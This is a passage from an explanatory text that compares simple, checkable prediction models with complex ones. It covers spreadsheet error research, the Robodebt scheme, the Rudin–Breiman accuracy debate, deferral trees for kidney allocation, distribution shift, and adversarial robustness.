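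That percentage would be much lower for a six-line scorecard, since company spreadsheets often contain thousands of formulas. The error rate per cell is a better guide. In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9% of cells wrong, which is close to the rate for look-ups on the Oxford ward. Panko cites rates of 1% to 5% for many simple tasks, including writing and programming.

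People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Across nine experiments, more than 1,000 participants inspected spreadsheets and found an average of 60% of the errors. In one of these experiments, experienced developers inspected a spreadsheet with 14 errors. Fewer than 60% caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14. In another study, experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors.

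Panko warns that omissions are especially hard to notice. In one experiment, 31% of the errors people made while building a spreadsheet were omissions. In another, with a different task, 53% were omissions, and almost all of these were missing figures, such as the number of workers in a crew. An inspector may read every formula, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still miss an omission. Omissions are also hard to notice in small models. Every line of the apartment formula is correct, but it is missing a line for bedrooms.

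People also overestimate how thoroughly they have checked. When an interviewer asked developers whether their spreadsheets might contain errors, they often said they couldn't see how, after all the time they had spent testing. Panko's explanation is that people remember the errors they caught but don't know how many they missed.

### Getting more out of a review

Software companies dealt with this problem by changing how people inspect code. They use teams, because one person who reads a program alone finds only 20% to 40% of its errors, while a team finds 60% to 80%. The process that Panko recommends for spreadsheets has four steps:

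1. The team goes through the program line by line, so that everybody understands what each part is for.
2. Each member inspects it alone, for no more than about an hour and at no more than about 100 lines an hour. Beyond those limits, people find far fewer errors.
3. The team combines its findings and ranks them by severity, but does not try to fix them yet.
4. Somebody keeps a record of the errors and confirms that the developers have corrected each one.

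At that pace, a team could inspect a scorecard, a rule list or a small decision tree in one session. An additive model with 5,000 stored numbers would take 50 sessions if the inspectors read every number, although plotting the curves would save most of that time.

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals caught 63% of the errors and groups caught 83%, with the largest gains on the errors that were hardest to find. If the three members had missed errors independently, the group would have caught 95% (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to overlook the same errors.

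A second reviewer may add less than expected. The Society of Actuaries (2008) reports that in Panko's research, groups of four had a detection rate two-thirds higher than individuals, while pairs showed no significant improvement. Many organisations rely on a second person to sign off the first one's work. A better second reviewer might be someone with different training, such as a doctor who reads a model after a statistician has.

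Inspectors who work separately can also estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one finds ten errors and another finds eight, and six are on both lists. The second inspector caught 60% of the first one's errors, which suggests that the second inspector's eight are about 60% of the total. The total would then be about 13, and the two have found 12. The true number is probably higher, because both may have missed the same difficult errors. Panko regrets that none of the audits of working spreadsheets used several separate inspectors, so nobody can say how many errors the auditors missed.

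Automatic checking tools are no substitute for careful reading. In one experiment that Panko cites, they caught only 27% of the planted errors.

For people who use a model case by case, the apartment experiments further suggest flagging unusual inputs, which had a clear effect, and asking users for their own judgement before they see the model's output. Clifton and colleagues propose a similar measure for hospitals, in which a computer hides a patient's earlier readings until the nurse has entered all the new ones. This might reduce the mistakes that follow a run of zeros, though having the computer assign and add the points would eliminate those mistakes.

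### Robodebt

Even a good review is useful only if someone acts on it. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to reclaim welfare payments, and its central rule was simple enough to check with a pocket calculator. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system divided a person's yearly earnings from tax records equally among the 26 fortnights of the year, then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income, and anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

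Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The system averages her earnings over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight, and flags her as possibly having hidden that amount in each of the 13 fortnights when she had no work. The tax record and the arithmetic are correct, but the averaging rule is wrong because many people who claim benefits have irregular earnings. She may need payslips from years ago to show that her reports were accurate, since the system went back as far as 2010.

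In 2014, before the system existed, the Department of Social Services received advice that averaging might not be consistent with the law. But the proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging, so they could not have found the flaw by reading it. The commission found that a senior official had intentionally misled the department while the proposal was being prepared.

Many people outside the government understood the rule once it was in use. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that later took office, lists victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts among those who raised concerns. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging.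 The scheme continued despite these concerns and decisions.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it complied with the law. The Canberra Times reports that a royal commission later criticised the Ombudsman's report for leaving out doubts about the scheme's legality, an omission that gave it a "veneer of legitimacy". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that another senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. It did not refer either official for prosecution, because it did not have enough admissible evidence.

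The scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government collected more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people, and agreed in 2020 to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims. The government had expected the scheme to recover money, and the people who received its letters paid for its mistakes. The government stopped relying on averages alone only after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the method broke the law, about five years after the department's first legal warning.

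## What simplicity costs in accuracy

A model that people can check is a poor choice if it makes far more mistakes than one they can't. A hospital that replaces a complicated model with a scorecard may catch more mistyped inputs and bad rules, but it may also misjudge patients the complicated model would have judged correctly. Statisticians and computer scientists have argued since at least 2001 about how much accuracy is lost by using simpler models.

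### Breiman against Rudin

The statistician Leo Breiman helped develop CART, the tree-growing program described earlier, and invented random forests, which combine the answers of many trees. In a 2001 paper on the "two cultures" of statistics, he wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods". He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

Rudin replied in 2025 that this conflict does not exist for most tabular data with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if people with the same features often end up differently. The Florida rule list gives the same prediction for any two 22-year-old men with two prior offences, but one may find a job and stay out of trouble while police arrest the other again. No model, however complex, can tell them apart using only age, sex and prior offences.

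Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he compared complicated models with poor simple ones. His linear models could not fit curved relationships, and he mistook the weakness of CART's greedy search for a weakness of decision trees in general. She thinks he had little choice, since the computers of 1984 could not have searched for better trees.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac, had raised a similar objection in a published comment on Breiman's paper. His models with 27 to 36 features all did equally well on new data, and his large scorecard slightly beat a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman answered that credit scoring was an exception, while Rudin considers it the norm. A scorecard with 30 features may be called simple because a person can read it line by line, but it has several times as many items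 as the seven or so that Rudin says people can handle at once.

### How noise makes room for simple models

Breiman and Rudin agree that most datasets allow many models with nearly the same error. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. He used it to argue against statisticians who believed that a well-fitting model had revealed how nature works. Rudin and her colleagues use it to argue that accurate simple models exist. Noise makes many models about equally good, and a large set of good models is likely to include simple ones.

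The effect of noise on two models is easy to calculate. Suppose that chance reverses a share q of all outcomes, whatever the features are. A model's error then becomes

q + (1 − 2q) × original error

If one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 14%, and chance reverses 20% of outcomes, their error rates rise to 26% and 28.4%. The gap between them shrinks from 4 percentage points to 2.4. If models within 3 points of the best count as "about equally good", the weaker model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

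Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that also involves the person who builds the model:

1. Noise makes error rates harder to measure. With 1,000 test cases, the typical sampling error for the better model above grows from about 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points.
2. A flexible model fits some of the accidents in its training data, so it does worse on new cases than on the old ones.
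3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler kind of model, such as shallower trees. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a tree fell.
4. Among the simpler models, a larger fraction is close to the best. The researchers found this on 19 datasets. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones.

An estimated 8% to 38.5% of the outcomes in real datasets are wrong or random, so the 20% in the example is realistic.

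The other half of the argument is that a large Rashomon set contains simple models. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) illustrates this with 100,000 possible models, of which 1% are good. Suppose 526 of the 100,000 are simple and are scattered at random among the rest. Each has a 1% chance of being good, so the chance that at least one is good is about 1 − 0.99⁵²⁶, or 99.5%. If only 0.1% of all models were good, that chance would fall to about 41%, and raising it back to 99.5% would take more than 5,000 simple models.

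Semenova and her co-authors admit that random scattering is artificial. In practice, the argument holds only if every complex model has a simple one that makes nearly the same predictions. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, think this is reasonable for decision trees. A sum of many trees always makes the same predictions as some single, deeper tree, which a shallow tree can often approximate. They report that for tabular data, a tree about five questions deep often performs as well as a model that combines many trees.

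### Where the argument can fail

A given kind of simple model may be unable to approximate the correct rule, even when the data contain no noise. In the earlier example of a machine that fails exactly when one valve is open and the other is closed, a tree with four leaves predicts every failure, but a scorecard that gives points for each valve can be right about at most three of the four combinations, whatever the points are. The tree is just as easy to check as the scorecard, so the loss of accuracy depends on which kind of simple model people choose.

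Nobody can verify the premise about good models directly either, because it concerns errors on all future cases. Semenova and colleagues suggest testing it indirectly by running several standard methods on the same data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a simple model is worth searching for. The search is less promising if one complicated method clearly outperforms the others.

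Calling models "about equally good" also means choosing how large a difference in accuracy to ignore. An analyst who accepts any model within one percentage point of the best accepts up to 1,000 extra errors in every 100,000 decisions. Those errors may be worth accepting for a model that people can check.

Flexible models do poorly on noisy data partly because they have too few cases to tell real patterns from chance ones, so extra data should help them more than it helps simpler models. A very large dataset is therefore a demanding test of Rudin's position.

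### Comparisons that found little or no loss

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) report such a test in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 US telephone survey to identify which of 442,067 people had ever had a heart attack. They compared ten types of model, including logistic regression, the explainable boosting machine described earlier, and XGBoost, a popular program that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. They also included two neural networks that other researchers had already trained on general tabular data.

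With all 39 features, every model had an AUROC of about 0.89, as dozens of earlier studies had also reported. But two of the features were an earlier diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, which people often get because of a heart attack. Removing these two features lowered every model's AUROC by about 0.05. The ten models' scores then differed by at most 0.0045, ranging from 0.8395 to 0.8440.

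Bin Tareaf and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of less than 0.005 would be too small to matter. The explainable boosting machine reached 0.8430 and met this standard against all nine alternatives. The best model, one of the pre-trained networks, ranked about one more pair in 1,000 correctly than the boosting machine did. It took 1,154 seconds to score about 88,000 people, while the boosting machine took 0.1 seconds. At a cut-off meant to catch 85% of past heart attacks, the boosting machine caught 84.8% and XGBoost 84.7%, with the same rate of false alarms.

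The choice of cut-off affected far more people than the choice of model. With a single cut-off for everyone, the boosting machine missed about a quarter of the women who had had a heart attack but only a ninth of the men, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The researchers nearly closed the gap by editing the readable model's terms for sex and adjusting its starting score for each sex. Using separate cut-offs for men and women worked just as well and doesn't require a readable model.

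These results are strong evidence that readable curves need not reduce accuracy on this kind of data. They are weaker evidence that the same holds for models short enough to calculate by hand, because the boosting machine used 37 features as well as terms for pairs of them. Logistic regression was only 0.0035 behind the best model, but it used the same 37 features. When the researchers kept only 15 features that people can report themselves, the boosting machine lost another 0.02, over four times the gap between the best and worst of the ten types of model. Shortening the form therefore reduced accuracy more than simplifying the calculation did. The loss might have been smaller if the researchers had chosen the 15 most useful features instead.

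Loan data give a similar result with a much smaller model. For a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked researchers to explain black-box predictions of who would default, because the organisers believed no accurate readable model existed. Rudin and colleagues tried seven types of model on the data. Six were right between 72% and 74% of the time, and a readable additive model did best. A tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. Accuracy varied by around two percentage points from one test sample to another, which is too much to rule out a loss of a point or so.

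The best-known comparisons for predicting rearrest are with COMPAS, which has an error rate similar to that of the three-rule Florida list. In a 2018 *Science Advances* article, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a linear model using only age and number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The maker of COMPAS disputed the article. Other researchers have collected 1,365 small decision trees for the same data, all with nearly the lowest achievable error, as expected from the Rashomon argument for an outcome this noisy.

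These comparisons show that courts gain little accuracy from a secret score. They are weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy, because the secret formula may itself be fairly simple.

A simple model can lead to better predictions if it helps people correct the data. Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions under New York's manholes, using repair tickets typed by dispatchers and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. But the power company's engineers could understand the regression model, and their comments helped her team fix errors in the data and refine the question. She credits this with making the predictions more accurate overall. This is her own recollection, and there was no comparison group, but comparing finished models on a fixed dataset would not measure this kind of benefit.

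### Comparisons that found a loss

In the study of fall risk at Johns Hopkins hospitals, whose re-weighted checklist appeared earlier, Ganjkhanloo and colleagues also tested a black-box model, XGBoost. Using the same 18 items that the nurses fill in, XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the checklist. With 22 more items, such as measures of mobility and the type of ward, the figures were 0.94 and 0.91. In both comparisons, XGBoost correctly ranked about three more out of every 100 pairs of one high-risk and one low-risk patient.

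Some of this lead may have little to do with falls, because the high-risk label mostly reflects the nurses' precautions and a model could score well by learning the nurses' habits. Of the 498 hospital stays in which a patient did fall, 108 ended up in the low-risk group. The original checklist also gave five points for a fall in the six months before admission, and the re-weighted one gives none. A nurse who read the new checklist would probably object to this change, but the AUROC doesn't show the problem.

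Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured the loss in accuracy from using simpler models on several datasets, including spam, diabetes and wine quality. Four types of black-box model had an average AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. The additive model, which can fit curves instead of only straight lines, thus closed half the gap between the linear model and the black-box average. The loss would be somewhat larger relative to the best of the four black boxes.

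Selbæk and Hammer attribute the remaining gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. In the machine with two valves, neither valve predicts anything alone, so an additive model would have two flat curves whose sum predicts nothing. Explaining a black box with one curve per feature also leaves out interactions, although the black box can still use them to predict. Adding terms for pairs of features, as explainable boosting machines do, can recover some of the lost accuracy, but people then have more terms to read.

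*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) compares a single sparse tree with XGBoost on 17 tabular datasets. The table shows six of the datasets.

| Data | Correct, single tree | Correct, XGBoost | Extra errors by the tree per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy-ageing poll | 80.3% | 80.0% | −3 |
| Home-equity loans (the FICO data) | 70.5% | 71.2% | 6 |
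| Android malware | 96.3% | 97.2% | 9 |
| Census incomes | 86.0% | 87.0% | 10 |
| Spam email | 92.5% | 95.3% | 27 |
| Telescope signals | 85.4% | 88.5% | 31 |

Across all 17 datasets, the tree was on average 1.8 percentage points less accurate. The difference was below one point on six datasets and above two on another six, with a maximum of 6.6. Even a small difference in accuracy can mean a large relative increase in errors. A spam filter based on the tree would misclassify about 75 emails in 1,000, about 60% more than XGBoost's 47.

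The pattern partly supports Rudin. On the three datasets where XGBoost was wrong at least a fifth of the time, which suggests noisy outcomes, the tree lost less than one point of accuracy. But XGBoost was also far from perfect on several datasets where the tree lost much more, so a high error rate does not guarantee that a simple model will perform nearly as well. Measuring the accuracy lost for a particular decision requires fitting both kinds of model to the relevant data and comparing them.

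### Passing on the hard cases

An organisation does not have to use the same model for every case. With deferral, a simple model decides the cases it handles well and passes on the rest to a person or to a more complicated model. Heile and colleagues build this into a decision tree by allowing each leaf either to make a prediction or to pass the case on. Their program looks for a tree with a low value of

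errors + η × cases passed on + τ × questions in the tree

where η and τ are penalties that the user sets. Suppose a leaf covers 100 cases. Its best prediction would be wrong for 20 of them, while the black box would be wrong for 8. If η is 0.1, passing the cases on costs 8 + 10 = 18, so the leaf passes them on. If η is 0.15, it costs 8 + 15 = 23, so the leaf makes the prediction itself.

A multistage tree sends these cases to a second small tree, which can pass some of them on again, until a black box decides whatever is left. For a dataset on bicycle rentals, two trees with 13 leaves in total came before the black box. A black box may seem better in some region only because it has memorised the training cases there, and then do badly on new ones. To avoid passing on cases for this reason, the method also trains each later stage on similar cases from outside the region, giving less weight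 to those further away.

When the trees could leave up to a quarter of cases unclassified, their accuracy rose from 92.5% to 95.0% on spam, close to XGBoost's 95.3%, and from 85.4% to 87.6% on the telescope signals. Heile and colleagues had to let the trees leave about 40% of cases unclassified to come within two percentage points of XGBoost on each of 25 datasets, though a much smaller share was enough for most datasets.

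*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests deferral on a decision about donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the US in 2023 were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in order of priority, and it deteriorates while they wait for somebody to accept. Coordinators can instead skip ahead to a patient who is likely to accept, but this is unfair to the people they skip.

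The system estimates the chance p that somebody will accept the kidney within the first 100 offers. The researchers counted wasting a kidney as twice as bad as skipping people unnecessarily. Keeping to the sequence therefore has an expected loss of 1 − p, and leaving it has an expected loss of 0.5p. These are equal when p is 2/3, so the system should recommend leaving the sequence whenever p is below 2/3.

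A decision tree and a set of 80 rules taken from a random forest, both readable models, each estimate p. Each gives a range that reflects how many past kidneys support its estimate. For a kidney with a very poor quality score and extensive scarring, the tree's range is 3% to 7%, which is entirely below 2/3, so the tree recommends leaving the sequence. For one group of better kidneys with some scarring, the range is 49% to 71%, which includes 2/3, so the tree abstains. If both models abstain or they contradict each other, the system defers. In the study, XGBoost then made the decision in place of a human expert.

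The table shows how often each approach was right about 21,574 kidneys that the researchers had set aside for testing.

| Which readable models gave a recommendation | Share of kidneys | Readable models correct | XGBoost correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and they agreed | 79.4% | 84.9% | 85.3% |
| Only the tree | 7.8% | 56.5% | 65.8% |
| Only the rule set | 6.4% | 60.6% | 65.3% |
| Neither, or they disagreed | 6.5% | deferred | 70.4% |
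| All kidneys | 100% | 80.2%, with XGBoost deciding the deferred cases | 81.5% |

The two readable models were almost as accurate as XGBoost when they agreed. Most of the loss in accuracy came from kidneys for which only one of them gave a recommendation. XGBoost was also less accurate on these kidneys than on the ones the system deferred, so the deferral rule did not pick out the hardest cases. If the system had deferred these kidneys too, it would have deferred about 21% of decisions instead of 6.5%, and its overall accuracy would have been about 81.2%, nearly the same as XGBoost's.

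The difference of 1.3 percentage points can be expressed as a number of kidneys. In the test data, 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality had gone to waste. With the threshold at 2/3, the readable system would have flagged 1,920 of them for faster placement, and XGBoost 2,079. The readable system therefore missed 159 more, or about one in 17 of the wasted kidneys. Pollack and colleagues can't say how many of these kidneys a patient would have received, because a flag does not guarantee that anyone accepts the organ.

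In return, doctors could review the 113 rules and parts of the tree that led to recommendations instead of thousands of separate decisions. The deferred cases remain a problem for manual checking. If a black box decides them, the people with the least clear-cut cases get no readable explanation. If a person decides them, accuracy depends on how well that person handles only difficult cases.

### Images, language and open-ended reasoning

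All these comparisons use tables with predefined columns. No model that a person can check by hand can now match large neural networks on images, language or open-ended reasoning. For example, a scorecard can't describe a photograph, summarise a medical record or work through an unfamiliar problem.

Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work with images and language. Her theory suggests this is partly because simpler models do well when outcomes are noisy, and there is little noise in whether a photograph contains a chair. The information is also spread over thousands of pixels or words that mean little on their own. The 2HELPS2B seizure score does draw on a complicated recording, but it simplifies only the last step. A trained person must first do the hardest step, which is turning the recording into answers to a few questions.

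The kidney study includes a medical example of what small models can't do. Pollack and colleagues asked an AI agent based on GPT-6, a large language model from OpenAI, to compare the 113 rules with medical research. The agent chose 18 research papers and two official documents, and set its own criteria for judging the rules. It recommended keeping 62 rules, asking doctors about 43 and considering the opposite action for eight.

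One of those eight recommends leaving the sequence for certain kidneys with good overall quality scores whose donors had very high creatinine, a sign of kidney injury. The agent cited recent studies in which patients who received injured kidneys did not necessarily fare worse. If those studies apply here, the rule reproduces an outdated practice of turning such kidneys down. As with the asthma rule, testing it against past records would not reveal the problem.

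The agent could flag the rule as doubtful because the rule was written in a readable form. But the agent's review is not a manual check, because nobody can follow how the agent reaches its verdict. Pollack and colleagues call the audit exploratory, and doctors would still have to read the studies and decide whether the agent is right.

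## How simple models stand up to changed data, attack and gaming

Most of the accuracy comparisons above tested models on data much like their training data. Once a model is in use, the population changes and some people try to get a particular answer out of it. A model that is easy to check is not always harder to break under these conditions.

### When the population changes

There are two reasons to expect a small model to lose less accuracy when the data change. A flexible model fits accidents in its training data, which don't recur. A model with many features also depends on more things staying the same. Suppose each feature has a 2% chance per year of changing its meaning, for example because hospitals adopt new diagnosis codes. The chance that at least one changes within a year is 17% for a model with nine features and 98% for one with 200. But each feature in the smaller model carries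 more weight, so a change in one does more damage.

Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that simple models are the better choice in fields where patterns keep shifting, such as medicine and finance. In one test, Lukas trained models on LendingClub loans from 2011 and 2012, then tried them on loans from 2015 and 2016. A transformer had the highest initial AUROC, 0.720, but its AUROC fell by 0.039 on the later loans. The AUROC of a logistic regression with eight features rose by 0.020, which put it at least 0.01 ahead of the transformer.

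A second test predicted deaths among intensive-care patients over a period when the hospital changed its diagnosis codes. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Period | Regression with 9 features | Neural network with all numeric features |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network ranked patients better than the regression in both later periods, which matters more to a hospital than how far the network's AUROC had fallen. Lukas still judges the result in the regression's favor because its AUROC barely changed. Changed data may not explain all of the network's drop. Lukas mentions no patients held back from the first period, so the 0.954 may have been measured on the same patients the network was trained on.

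Lukas also collected comparisons from 15 fields. The complex model won in all five stable fields, which include protein structure and board games. In the ten fields where patterns shift, Lukas counts eight wins for the simple model, again mostly because its performance dropped less when the data changed. One of those eight is a tie between COMPAS and a model with two features. If only performance on the changed data counts, the simple models have six wins, one tie and three losses.

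Lukas calls the collection exploratory and concedes that researchers don't report such comparisons consistently, so it covers only fields where someone published a test on changed data. Lukas thinks this gap favours complex models, because researchers are more likely to publish a test that their complex model passes. That is plausible, but Lukas doesn't measure it.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) reports a larger and more uniform test, but it left out the models that people can check. It compared 19 methods, all neural networks or combinations of many trees, on 15 tasks. Methods that were more accurate before a change in the data tended to be more accurate after it. On the FICO loan data, the best standard method lost 23 percentage points of accuracy on applicants from a different risk group. The single tree described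 earlier was less than one point behind XGBoost on FICO data, so the choice of model mattered far less than the change of population. Typical losses may be smaller, because Gardner and colleagues deliberately chose tasks with a clear loss.

### Larger models that lasted better

Some larger models have declined less over time than simpler ones. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* (2023), Guo, Steinberg and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next day's medical codes from a patient's history at Stanford's hospitals, then used its output to predict events such as death in hospital. On tasks where performance declined over time, its AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% for a logistic regression. But the regression had yes-or-no features for the diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests in each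 of four time periods, so nobody could have checked it by hand either.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) fitted seven models to 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tracked the models' performance for nine years. All seven kept ranking patients well but overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The overestimate grew over time for the regressions and stayed small for a random forest and a neural network. The models overestimated the risk partly because kidney injuries had become rarer, falling from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions according to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*.

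How much a model drifts depends on more than its number of weights. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, which studied the same hospitals, found that one regression for predicting deaths, fitted with a penalty on large weights, drifted about as little as the random forest. Reviews of other medical models also give mixed results. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes one study in which logistic regression kept its predicted risks accurate while tree-based models became overconfident, and another in which the regression failed badly.

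The number of variables a model uses may matter more than how simple its formula is. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, a review, concludes that using few variables and adjusting a model locally do more to help it work in new hospitals than a complex design does. One example is a random forest with 20 variables, whose inputs a nurse could check but whose calculation she could not. It worked moderately well in five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there.

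### Adjusting a model that has drifted

A widely used score can become much less accurate over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that in Britain and Ireland in 2001, EuroSCORE predicted a death rate of 5.6% when the actual rate was 4.1%. By 2011, the predicted rate had risen to 7.6%, while the actual rate had fallen to 2.8%.

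If only the overall rate has changed, a scorecard is easy to repair. Suppose a hospital uses the 2HELPS2B seizure score and finds that 27% of its patients with 3 points have seizures, instead of the predicted 50%, with a similar shift at the other totals. The hospital can change the constant from −3 to −4, which gives each total the risk previously listed for the total one point lower. The six items and their points stay the same, so staff only have to learn the new risk table.

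Lukas's claim that large models are expensive to recalibrate is only partly true, because engineers can leave the model alone and correct its output. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* lists standard ways to do this, including one that fits a single number. Refitting the whole model is harder, and *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* warns that it can overfit if there is little new data. Even here, large models already trained on many other patients may have an advantage, since *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* notes that they need fewer labelled examples to adapt to a new task. A scorecard's remaining advantage is that a doctor can see which item no longer makes sense.

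### Many tiny changes

An attacker can also alter the inputs deliberately. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show why this works so well on a linear model with many features. The attacker changes every feature by a small amount ε, upwards if its weight is positive and downwards if it is negative. Every change then pushes the score in the same direction:

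change in score = ε × average size of the weights × number of features

Suppose a linear model scores an image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1 and weights that average 0.1 in size. Changing each pixel by 0.01, too little for most people to notice, can move the score by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, enough to raise a predicted probability from under 1% to over 99%. In a model with six features and weights of 1, changing each feature by 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.06.

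Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by a quarter of its range, although people could still read the digits easily. A neural network they trained on altered images of all ten digits got only 17.9% of such images wrong. They argue that a linear model cannot learn this resistance because its score changes at the same rate everywhere, while a network can learn to give a steady answer around each training image.

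Having few features protects a model against many tiny changes, but not against one large change. A false "yes" for brief rhythmic discharges adds two points to a 2HELPS2B score and can raise the estimated risk from 27% to 73%. Near a cut-off, such as the score's 2 hertz threshold, even a small change can add or remove a point. Someone checking the recording would find either error, but nobody would find 10,000 invisible changes by looking at a picture.

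### Small networks that could not learn to resist

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known evidence against small models. For each training image, its method searches for the alteration within a fixed limit that most increases the network's error, then adjusts the network to classify the altered image correctly.

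They repeated this on handwritten digits while doubling the size of the network. The smallest networks could learn to read ordinary digits, but when trained against a strong attack, they gave the same answer for every image. A much larger network read 98.8% of ordinary digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in the tests. Mądry and colleagues explain the small networks' failure with geometry. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but if each point can move anywhere within a small square, the boundary has to bend around the squares, and a small network may not be able to represent it.

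Other researchers disagree about how a network's size affects its resistance to attack. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) argues that extra capacity is a liability and that Mądry and colleagues' networks did not use all the capacity they had. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that larger networks resisted one family of attacks better but were more vulnerable to another, called CW. However, Mądry and colleagues' large digit-recognition network was still 94% accurate against a version of CW, so the training method may matter as much as the size. None of these experiments involved a scorecard or a short rule list.

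### A lower limit on sensitivity

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a more general result about size. A model's sensitivity, L, is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If a model with p adjustable parameters fits n examples closely, and each example has d dimensions, then

L ≥ about √(nd/p)

For 60,000 digit images of 784 pixels each, a network with 60,000 parameters has a sensitivity of at least about 28. To bring this limit down to 1, the network would need about 47 million parameters. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the proof runs as follows:

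1. In many dimensions, a function with low sensitivity gives nearly the same output for almost all typical inputs. This is the isoperimetry condition in the title.
2. The chance that one such function matches the random part of n outcomes is therefore tiny, at most about e^(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about eᵖ clearly different functions.
4. The chance that any of them matches is at most about e^(p − nd/L²), which is negligible unless p is at least nd/L². Rearranging this gives the limit above.

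Bubeck and Sellke compare the result with Mądry and colleagues' digit networks, whose accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and was still rising at three million. Digit images vary in fewer ways than their 784 pixels allow, and with a more realistic number of dimensions the formula predicts one to ten million parameters. They call this comparison highly speculative. The requirement is weaker for other kinds of data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition in step 1 and gets a limit of √(n/p), so about as many parameters as examples may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that extends such limits to the error measures commonly used in classification.

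The formula would make every scorecard look bad if it were applied carelessly. For a five-item scorecard fitted to the census data described earlier, with 32,561 people and 36 features, it gives √(32,561 × 36 / 5), or about 484. Yet the card shows that changing one yes-or-no answer moves the score by at most five points.

The formula doesn't apply here because it covers only models that fit their training data below the noise level. Such a model has a smaller training error than the randomness of the outcomes should allow, because it has fitted some of that randomness. A model made of five whole numbers is too small to memorise the incomes of 32,561 people. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the need for a large model.

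A simple model can therefore be both fairly accurate and insensitive to small changes when predicting noisy outcomes such as rearrest, though not when recognising images.

### Gaming a published rule

The people a model judges can also change their answers or behaviour to get the result they want. This is the main argument for keeping a rule secret, and a short public rule is the easiest kind to exploit. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned how the government decided who was eligible for benefits. The resulting manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

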